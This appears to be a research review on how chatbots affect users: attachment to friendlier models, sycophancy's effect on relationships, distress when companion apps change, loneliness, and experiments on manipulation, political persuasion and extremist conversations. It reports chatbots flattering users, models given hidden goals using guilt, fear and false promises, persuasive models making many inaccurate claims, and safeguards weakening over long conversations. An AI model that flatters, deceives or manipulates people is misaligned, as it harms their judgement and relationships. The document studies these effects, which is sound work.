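Researchers therefore use substitutes, and each leaves out something important. *VERA-MH* (2026) has language models play suicidal users, then scores the conversations against a rubric that clinicians helped write. The simulated users can react to the chatbot, but may not react as a suicidal person would. In the replayed chats, the person's messages are real, but each later message responds to the original chatbot, so the transcript can't show how the person would have responded to a better reply.

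Expert ratings don't settle which replies are better. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to people in serious distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the replies improved, but the clinicians were reading transcripts and couldn't know whether anyone was safer as a result.

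## What does repeated use do to well-being and relationships?

In trials lasting three or four weeks, the kind of chatbot people talked to made very little difference to their well-being on average. But people grew more attached to friendlier chatbots, and flattering ones left them slightly less satisfied with their social lives. Lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and there is weaker evidence that doing so makes them lonelier.

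### How to adjust a chatbot's friendliness

The best evidence on attachment comes from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or AISI. They varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user, for example by joking, confiding in the user, or claiming to have feelings and experiences.

They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. It works like this:

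1. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers.
2. The researchers had language models write about 16,000 examples that paired a warm, relationship-seeking reply with a cold, formal reply to the same message.
3. They used these pairs to train one extra list of numbers. Adding it at a particular layer makes the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the cold reply more likely.
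4. During each conversation, they multiplied this list by a chosen strength and added the result to the layer's numbers.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1, and the steering vector was 1, −2 and 0.5. Adding the vector at a strength of 1 would change the layer's numbers to 3, 3 and 1.5. At a strength of 0.5, they would move half as far, to 2.5, 4 and 1.25. At a strength of −1, they would move in the opposite direction, to 1, 7 and 0.5, and the chatbot would become colder. The trial used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

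In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different strengths of the vector. The chatbot seemed steadily friendlier as the strength rose, and its replies stayed almost as coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whatever the merits. Its sycophancy score on a standard test rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

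### A month with a friendly chatbot

These are the average differences between people with a friendly chatbot (strengths above 0) and people with a distant one (strengths below 0), on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Friendly minus distant |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
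| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The novelty of the friendly chatbots wore off. People found them 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, people became sadder about the conversations ending, and the sadness grew faster among those with a friendly chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction.

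There is reason to be cautious about the comparison with addiction. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people often feel a little sad when a daily activity ends. But that wouldn't explain why sadness increased more with the friendly chatbots, since the study ended the same way for everyone.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people liked the chatbot less over time but felt sadder about the conversations ending, which the researchers call a signal of dependency forming. This group includes anyone whose scores moved in those directions, even slightly. About 25% of people would have been in it if both scores had risen or fallen at random.

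The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a friendly chatbot instead of a distant one, about one more person showed this pattern. There was about one more for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a distant one.

People were most attached to the chatbot at a friendliness strength of 0.5 and less attached at 1, perhaps because a machine that claims a rich emotional life becomes off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming friendlier. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their chatbot at 0.28, so another modest increase would bring it close to the level that produced the most attachment.

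### Did it improve people's well-being?

After a conversation, people with a friendly chatbot felt slightly more positive than people with a distant one, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The benefit shrank over the month.

By the end, friendliness had made no clear difference to emotional health (a combination of questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with friends and family). The plausible range for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect.

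The topic of conversation did make a difference. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (plausible range 0.01 to 0.11). The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference can't be because unhappy people chose to talk about their feelings.

The two groups may have differed because discussing politics did some good, not because talking about feelings did harm. To check, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people in their other study, who had talked to the chatbot only once. The group that talked about feelings was no worse off than those people, while the politics group was better off. This suggests that people who talked about feelings missed out on a benefit but were not harmed.

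That second comparison is much weaker evidence because it wasn't randomised. The paper also gives the politics group's advantage as 0.09 with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.25. An estimate should normally be near the middle of its range, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot doesn't have to be a companion to affect someone's relationships. It can also do so by agreeing with them about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done or planned to do:

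| What the models responded to | People approved | Models approved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models approved of users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since a relative increase can't be calculated from a baseline of 0%.

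The 0% also results from how the researchers chose the posts. They took only cases that the Reddit community had decided against the author, so the models could differ from the community only by being kinder. The general requests are a fairer comparison, but the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which left 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model.

Chatbots often flatter people in language that sounds neutral. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes someone who pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Participants in the experiments rated flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

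### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they talked with a chatbot, over eight messages, about a conflict from their own lives. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

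| Experiment | Effect of approval on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, 804 people | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, 801 people | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, 800 people | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are large effects for such a short exchange. They were smaller when the conflict was real, presumably because people already had their own view of what had happened. In letters to the other person, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after approving ones.

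Telling people that a human had written the reply didn't change its effect on their judgement, although they trusted the supposed human more. Whether the reply was warm or mechanical in style also made no clear difference to their judgement. People rated the approving replies as better and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery. If people would rate their willingness to apologise at 5 without advice, a half-point gap could mean that flattery lowered it to 4.5 or that criticism raised it to 5.5. The researchers considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

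More apologising isn't always better, either. Some of the people who became less willing to apologise in the real conflicts may have had nothing to apologise for, since nobody outside those conflicts had judged who was right. In the imagined conflicts, other people had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot and ran for much longer. It randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that looked for flaws in their reasoning, or no chatbot, and analyzed data from 1,364 of them. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. All three chatbots were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions.

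The researchers chose topics on which flattery could be costly, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Any effects could therefore be larger than they would be in ordinary use, where many questions give a chatbot little to flatter. The main comparisons were between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots:

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.19 lower | Yes |
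| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that one might be wrong | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | No |

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Most of this shift happened early and lasted. The type of chatbot made no clear difference to people's emotional well-being.

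On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. We can't tell from these averages whether satisfaction fell in the first group or rose in the second. We also can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no chatbot, because people without one completed only the first and last surveys, so they gave no weekly answers to compare.

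Ibrahim and colleagues think that being understood without effort makes ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points, and people with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social interactions. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt. Someone who had just fallen out with a friend might report both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction whatever the chatbot wrote.

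A separate experiment with 592 people partly supports this explanation. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (0.26 standard deviations). If they act on that feeling, they won't discuss the problem with a friend who might have disagreed with the chatbot.

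The team also tested a simpler explanation, that flattery turns people against whoever they are in conflict with. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. This gives some reason to think that criticism caused part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, the two teams asked different questions, and someone can feel less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more.

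Many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives. In the last experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each type of chatbot without knowing which was which. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one as their favourite, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice.

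### When a companion disappears

Trials of the general public include few people who depend on a chatbot, so researchers also look at what happens when a service stops working. AISI studied outages of Character.AI. During one on 10 June 2025, posting on Reddit rose to more than 30 times its normal rate of about 33 posts an hour. People posting during outages described anxiety, restlessness, poor sleep and neglected responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

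Posts surge partly because people want to know whether the service is down. Thirty times the normal rate is about 1,000 posts an hour, in a community of around 2.5 million. The descriptions of withdrawal are stronger evidence of dependence than the number of posts.

Teenagers have described similar feelings when they voluntarily tried to quit Character.AI. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes one who wrote, "I try to quit, but I feel empty."

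*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied lasting changes to AI chatbots rather than temporary outages, including the closure of the companion app Soulmate, Replika's removal of erotic role-play, and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025. It compared posts from before and after 19 such events, using Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for unrelated changes.

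After a typical event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds of it expressing stress by 6%. The odds of it expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%.

Suicidal expression increased more when a change removed something people needed to continue the relationship, such as the companion itself or a way of talking to it. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the change, such as a way for people to save their conversations.

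These estimates are rough. Software classified the posts by their words and short phrases, and it may have mistaken an angry joke for despair. The people who post after a companion disappears may also differ from those who post on an ordinary day. Do and colleagues mostly included events that had already caused complaints, so the average change to a chatbot is probably less upsetting than the ones they studied.

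Distress at losing an AI companion also doesn't mean that having it did any harm. People grieve when a close friend moves abroad, even if the friendship was good for them. But this distress shows that a company can hurt many people at once by changing a product, even if the change makes it safer.

### Does loneliness lead to chatbot use, or the other way round?

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT published two of the best-known early studies in 2025. In their four-week experiment, which Do and colleagues cite, people who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned features such as text or voice, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The link with heavy use could mean that chatbots made people lonely, or that lonely people used them more. The companion study used OpenAI's own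 records and surveys of ChatGPT users, which can't distinguish between these explanations either.

Following people for longer can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). People who felt less socially connected tended to use chatbots more for company later. Increased use also predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it didn't clearly predict a fall in the broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

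Even when chatbot use comes before loneliness, it may not be the cause. Suppose a man starts talking to a chatbot the week his girlfriend leaves him, and by the next survey he has also lost touch with the friends they shared. His chatbot use came before much of his loneliness, but the breakup caused both.

Studies of companion apps have trouble separating the effects of an app from the distress that led people to use it. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' Reddit posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people who didn't use it. In the same project, researchers interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Matching users with non-users on their earlier posts can't account for a breakup that nobody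 posted about.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots harm well-being by replacing time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three in that second survey. The same pattern would appear if people with low well-being withdrew from their friends and then filled the time with a chatbot.

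How heavily people used chatbots had no clear direct link with their well-being a year later, once the researchers adjusted for their well-being at the start. Chatbot use could also affect well-being indirectly, by changing how much time people spend with others, but this estimated effect was tiny, at about −0.02 standard deviations. Nearly two-thirds of the participants didn't return for the second survey, and heavy users were less likely to return than light users. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment can't show what happened to the people who left.

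There is also evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues report that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, which lasted a week, people felt less lonely after each use. This is consistent with the longer studies, because a chatbot could make each evening less lonely and still leave someone with fewer friends a year later, if they would otherwise have spent those evenings with people.

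Loneliness seems more likely than not to lead people to use chatbots. Chatbot use may also make people lonelier, but the evidence is mixed, and the effect on the average user is probably small. The effect may also depend on the product, since loneliness fell faster among students who used Flourish, the app that encourages people to contact others.

Researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning lonely people to get either a companion app or no chatbot, then following both groups for a year. They could also ask a random half of willing heavy users to stop for two months. They would need to wait for any withdrawal to pass before measuring well-being, since distress in the first few days would make stopping look worse than it is.

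### How large are the effects?

The differences between the randomised groups are small compared with the differences between people. Suppose we pick one person at random from each of two groups whose averages differ by d standard deviations. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that the person from the group with the lower average has the lower score is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50%.

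| Comparison | d | Chance that the first person scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or political topics: emotional health after a month | 0.06 | 51.7% |
| Sycophantic or neutral chatbot: satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 | 55.6% |

You could therefore learn almost nothing about someone's emotional health from the topic they discussed. Most of the variation in emotional health comes from other parts of people's lives.

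A small average effect can still affect many people. Suppose 10% of people have emotional health poor enough to need treatment. If everyone's emotional health score fell by 0.06 standard deviations, that share would rise to about 11.1%, or 11,000 more people in every million.

The average may also hide larger effects on a few people. If one person in ten got worse by 0.6 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would again fall by 0.06. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such a vulnerable group in their three-week trial, but the effects on their main outcomes were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This is modestly reassuring, although comparing subgroups requires far more participants than the main comparisons do.

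## Can chatbots manipulate people about health, money and politics?

A chatbot with a hidden goal can change many people's investment choices and political opinions in a single conversation. Such chatbots had much less effect on health choices in a large Google DeepMind study. It is less clear how much of this counts as manipulation, because chatbots change minds nearly as well when they mostly argue for one side.

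### What counts as manipulation

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to sell a sleep supplement to a tired father. The chatbot could influence him in several ways:

- Rational persuasion: it shows him the trial results and the side effects, and he decides whether they are good enough.
- Manipulation: it makes him feel so guilty about snapping at his children that he buys the supplement without asking whether it works.
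- Deception: it falsely tells him that nobody in the trial had side effects.
- Coercion: it locks him out of his own sleep records until he buys.

Akbulut and colleagues, who ran the Google DeepMind study, treat deception as one kind of manipulation because it also gets around a person's reasoning. Under coercion, by contrast, the father can still reason, but the chatbot has taken away his other options.

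Persuasion can be hard to tell from manipulation. Telling a smoker that his daughter is frightened for him appeals to guilt, but her fear may be real and a good reason to quit. A chatbot can also mislead someone with true statements if it leaves out others that matter. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on concealment. It treats influence as manipulative partly because the user has no reason to suspect that the adviser has another goal.

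Manipulation always harms the process of deciding, even if the decision turns out well. An attempt leads to a harmful outcome only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Bad outcomes can also happen without manipulation, for example when a man hears honest arguments for a risky fund, buys it and loses money.

### One participant's path

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on finance, health and public policy in the UK, the US and India. A British participant in the finance test might have gone through these steps:

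1. She learns that she is trying out an investment platform and reads about two funds. The Global Market Fund holds 500 of the world's largest companies, and £1,000 in it might gain £80 in a good year or lose £20 in a bad one. The Future Innovation Fund holds newer technology companies and might gain or lose £250 or more.
2. She divides an imaginary £1,000 between them, aiming for the most profit over five years. She puts £700 in the Global Market Fund.
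3. She discusses the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges. She doesn't know that the researchers have told it to argue for the Future Innovation Fund.
4. She divides the £1,000 again and now puts £600 in the Future Innovation Fund. The researchers count this as a flipped belief.
5. The platform locks her strategy and asks whether she would like a professional adviser to help her apply it to her own money.
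6. She gets an extra £1, which she can keep or stake on her strategy. She expects to get back £2 if the strategy does well in a replay of past markets, £1 if it stagnates and 50p if it does badly.

The researchers never ran the replay and told her so afterwards. If she had preferred the Future Innovation Fund from the start, they would have counted the conversation as strengthening her belief only if she moved at least half of the money she had put in the other fund.

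The other tests followed the same pattern. In the health test, people chose between two invented supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply. In the policy test, they discussed an issue such as police use of live facial recognition and could then sign a petition or donate to a campaign group.

### How the groups compared

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In one, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The control group used no chatbot and read six cards slanted towards one option.

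Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. Among people who at first preferred the other fund, 153 switched after reading the cards and 282 didn't, so the odds of switching were 153 ÷ 282, or 0.54. With the model told to manipulate, 327 switched and 175 didn't, so the odds were 1.87. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 3.4, where 1 would mean no difference. The share of people who switched was 65% with the model and 35% with the cards, so the model nearly doubled the rate rather than multiplying it by 3.4.

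The paper's counts give these shares for the main outcomes:

| | Cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: flipped belief | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: flipped belief | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
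| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: flipped belief | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, both versions of the model clearly beat the cards on all three measures. In policy, both did better at changing opinions and getting people to sign, but the small increase in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version told to manipulate beat the cards, and only at flipping beliefs. The version given only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

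Part of the explanation may be that Gemini was dull when it promoted supplements. People in the health test rated it as more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful than people in the other tests did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in caution about health may have made it stick closely to its instructions.

The unusually persuasive health cards also affect the ranking of the three subjects. The model told to manipulate strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but the finance cards strengthened very few beliefs. The study doesn't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health than about their money, and the tasks differed too much for the raw percentages to settle the question.

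Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed clearly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only five of 12. In the health and policy tests, people in India were more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

These comparisons pooled all three groups, including people who had only read cards. They show that people in India responded differently to the experiment as a whole, not that a chatbot could manipulate them more easily. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries. Still, the different responses in India are a good reason not to assume that British or American results apply elsewhere.

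### A tendency to manipulate is not the same as success

The researchers also measured how often the model tried to manipulate people. They looked for eight tactics:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- blaming or attacking an out-group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- making false promises
- pressing the person to conform
- inventing urgency or scarcity

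In the policy conversations, an LLM judge found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given a hidden goal but not told to manipulate.

Replies with these tactics were more than three times as common in one group as in the other, yet the two versions changed people's opinions about equally often. A developer would therefore conclude that one version was much more dangerous if it counted manipulative replies, but not if it measured changes of opinion.

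Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. But the researchers didn't assign tactics at random, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person already isn't being persuaded. They also tested many links between tactics and persuasion without adjusting for the number of tests.

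The evidence that more manipulation doesn't bring more success is strongest for public policy. In finance and health, the model told to manipulate did clearly better than the other version on three of the four belief measures. Nobody counted the manipulative tactics in those conversations, so the model may have done better because it manipulated more or because of another difference in the instructions, such as the other version's ban on deception.

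The counts are rough. The judge correctly labelled about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a harder set. Many of the tactics depend on context. For example, a warning counts as an appeal to fear only if the model has exaggerated the danger.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between attempts to manipulate people and the effects of those attempts. They had 1,035 people in the UK and the US ask GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as encouraging high-risk investment. People rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion didn't track how much people's beliefs changed.

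That result has its own weakness, because the researchers measured the size of each change but not its direction. Someone the chatbot pushed toward the opposite view counted the same as someone it persuaded. Shen and colleagues also asked language models to predict the changes directly. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for at most a quarter of the variation.

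### How much of the effect was manipulation?

Manipulative tactics probably explain little of the models' success, at least in finance and policy. The model given only a hidden goal did nearly as well as the one told to manipulate, and more than 90% of its policy replies contained none of the eight tactics. Much of the hidden-goal model's success could have come from legitimate argument.

The control group makes it hard to separate the effects of manipulation from those of ordinary conversation. People who read the cards saw a one-sided case but couldn't ask questions. A participant who didn't understand why technology shares are volatile could ask Gemini, and might have changed her mind because she understood the choice better. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed another group that talked to an honest, balanced chatbot.

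A change of mind also didn't mean a worse decision. If we take the fund descriptions at face value, the riskier fund has the higher average return if more than 57.5% of years are good. The fund didn't exist, so nobody knew how often good years would come, and neither choice was a mistake. Staking the bonus was quite sensible too. If doubling and halving were equally likely, someone who staked £1 would get back £1.25 on average.

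Invented products probably made people easier to persuade, since nobody had long-held opinions about the Future Innovation Fund. It might take much more than a short chat to change someone's mind about their own pension or a medicine they already take.

Finally, the researchers told the model to push, so the 8.8% figure is not the rate at which Gemini manipulates ordinary users. In a separate test with simulated users, the model used one of the tactics in 22.3% of replies when it had a hidden goal, but in only 1.9% when it was told just to help the user decide.

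The study is better evidence about what someone could do with a chatbot they control. A company that runs a shopping or investment assistant gives it instructions that the user never sees. The company's influence depends on how the chatbot uses the conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five products on offer was sponsored. When a chatbot only listed the sponsored products first, 26.8% of people chose one, which wasn't clearly more than with an ordinary search page.

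### Political persuasion with many facts, some of them false

The largest experiments on political persuasion found that chatbots persuade best when they make many factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at AISI or universities, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

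The conditions moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. When the researchers recontacted some participants a month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

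In these experiments, tailoring arguments to what the chatbot knew about each user, a common worry, added only about 0.4 points to the persuasive effect. Larger models were more persuasive, but how a company had trained its model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by about 3 points.

The researchers made a small version of Llama about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding a second model to choose its replies. They trained the second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot can therefore do without the leading companies' models and avoid their safeguards.

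The drawback is inaccuracy. Overall, an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as mostly accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were mostly accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

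The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. To test this, the researchers told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show whether a model that made false claims much more often would persuade more people.

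Whether this is manipulation is debatable. A claim about hospital waiting times appeals to reason, and a wrong figure may not be intended to deceive. But nobody can check 22 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes. A person who changes their mind because the evidence sounds overwhelming is partly trusting the chatbot, and in these experiments chatbots were least reliable when they were most persuasive.

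### From opinions to actions

Persuading someone to act seems to work differently from changing their opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults for *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* and had chatbots ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political.

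The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. They raised donations to the groups behind the petitions by only about 8p per person.

Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed most among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. The chatbots were therefore partly getting supporters to do something they might have been happy to do anyway, which is less worrying than winning over opponents by trickery.

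Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They compared only eight strategies, and most were about equally good at getting signatures, so they could easily have missed a real correlation. But if the finding holds, researchers who measure only opinions could overlook a chatbot that is very good at getting people to act.

Chatbots can also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Claude changed more opinions and raised more real money for charity. But the conversations were typed, and canvassers may be much less persuasive when nobody can see or hear them.

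An ordinary adviser may have far less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery with a £97 prize and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest got no advice. The researchers truthfully told those who got advice whether their adviser was ChatGPT or a person. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give.

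With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a modest effect is still possible. Even so, the models that raised signatures and donations were instructed to do so, and this contrast suggests that a chatbot's instructions matter a great deal.

### Extremist views in private chats

By agreeing with users, chatbots might strengthen extremist beliefs as well as delusions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, tested how chatbots respond to such beliefs, with funding from AISI. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) describe 180 conversations in which analysts posed as users with antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant leanings. Some of these characters were only curious, some were already convinced, and some wanted to act.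 The analysts tested ten chatbots and scored 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical). These are seven of the ten:

| Chatbot | Average risk | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Arya, from the fringe social network Gab | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi (companion) | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika (companion) | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.9 | 14 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 0 |

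Arya often brought up antisemitic or anti-migrant ideas that the analyst hadn't mentioned. About one in 30 replies from the nine mainstream chatbots was high-risk. None of the ten chatbots encouraged violence, and even Arya argued against it. The most common serious fault was endorsing or introducing a conspiracy theory.

A chatbot's record on one sensitive subject doesn't reliably predict its record on another. Grok 4 was among the safest here, but the newer Grok 4.3 was among the worst in the simulated suicidal crises that Liao and colleagues studied.

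Average risk in the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 in the first reply to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it rejected an extremist claim at first and adopted it by the end. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, which fits the evidence from long conversations about delusions. But the analysts may have caused some of the rise, because they could depart from their script to press a chatbot when they noticed a weakness. The later messages may therefore have been harder to handle.

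The set-up may also have made companion apps look worse, because the analysts gave their companions personalities that were "judgement-free", "edgy" and "unafraid to speak the truth". Many users might choose such a companion, but the results don't show how a gentler one would respond.

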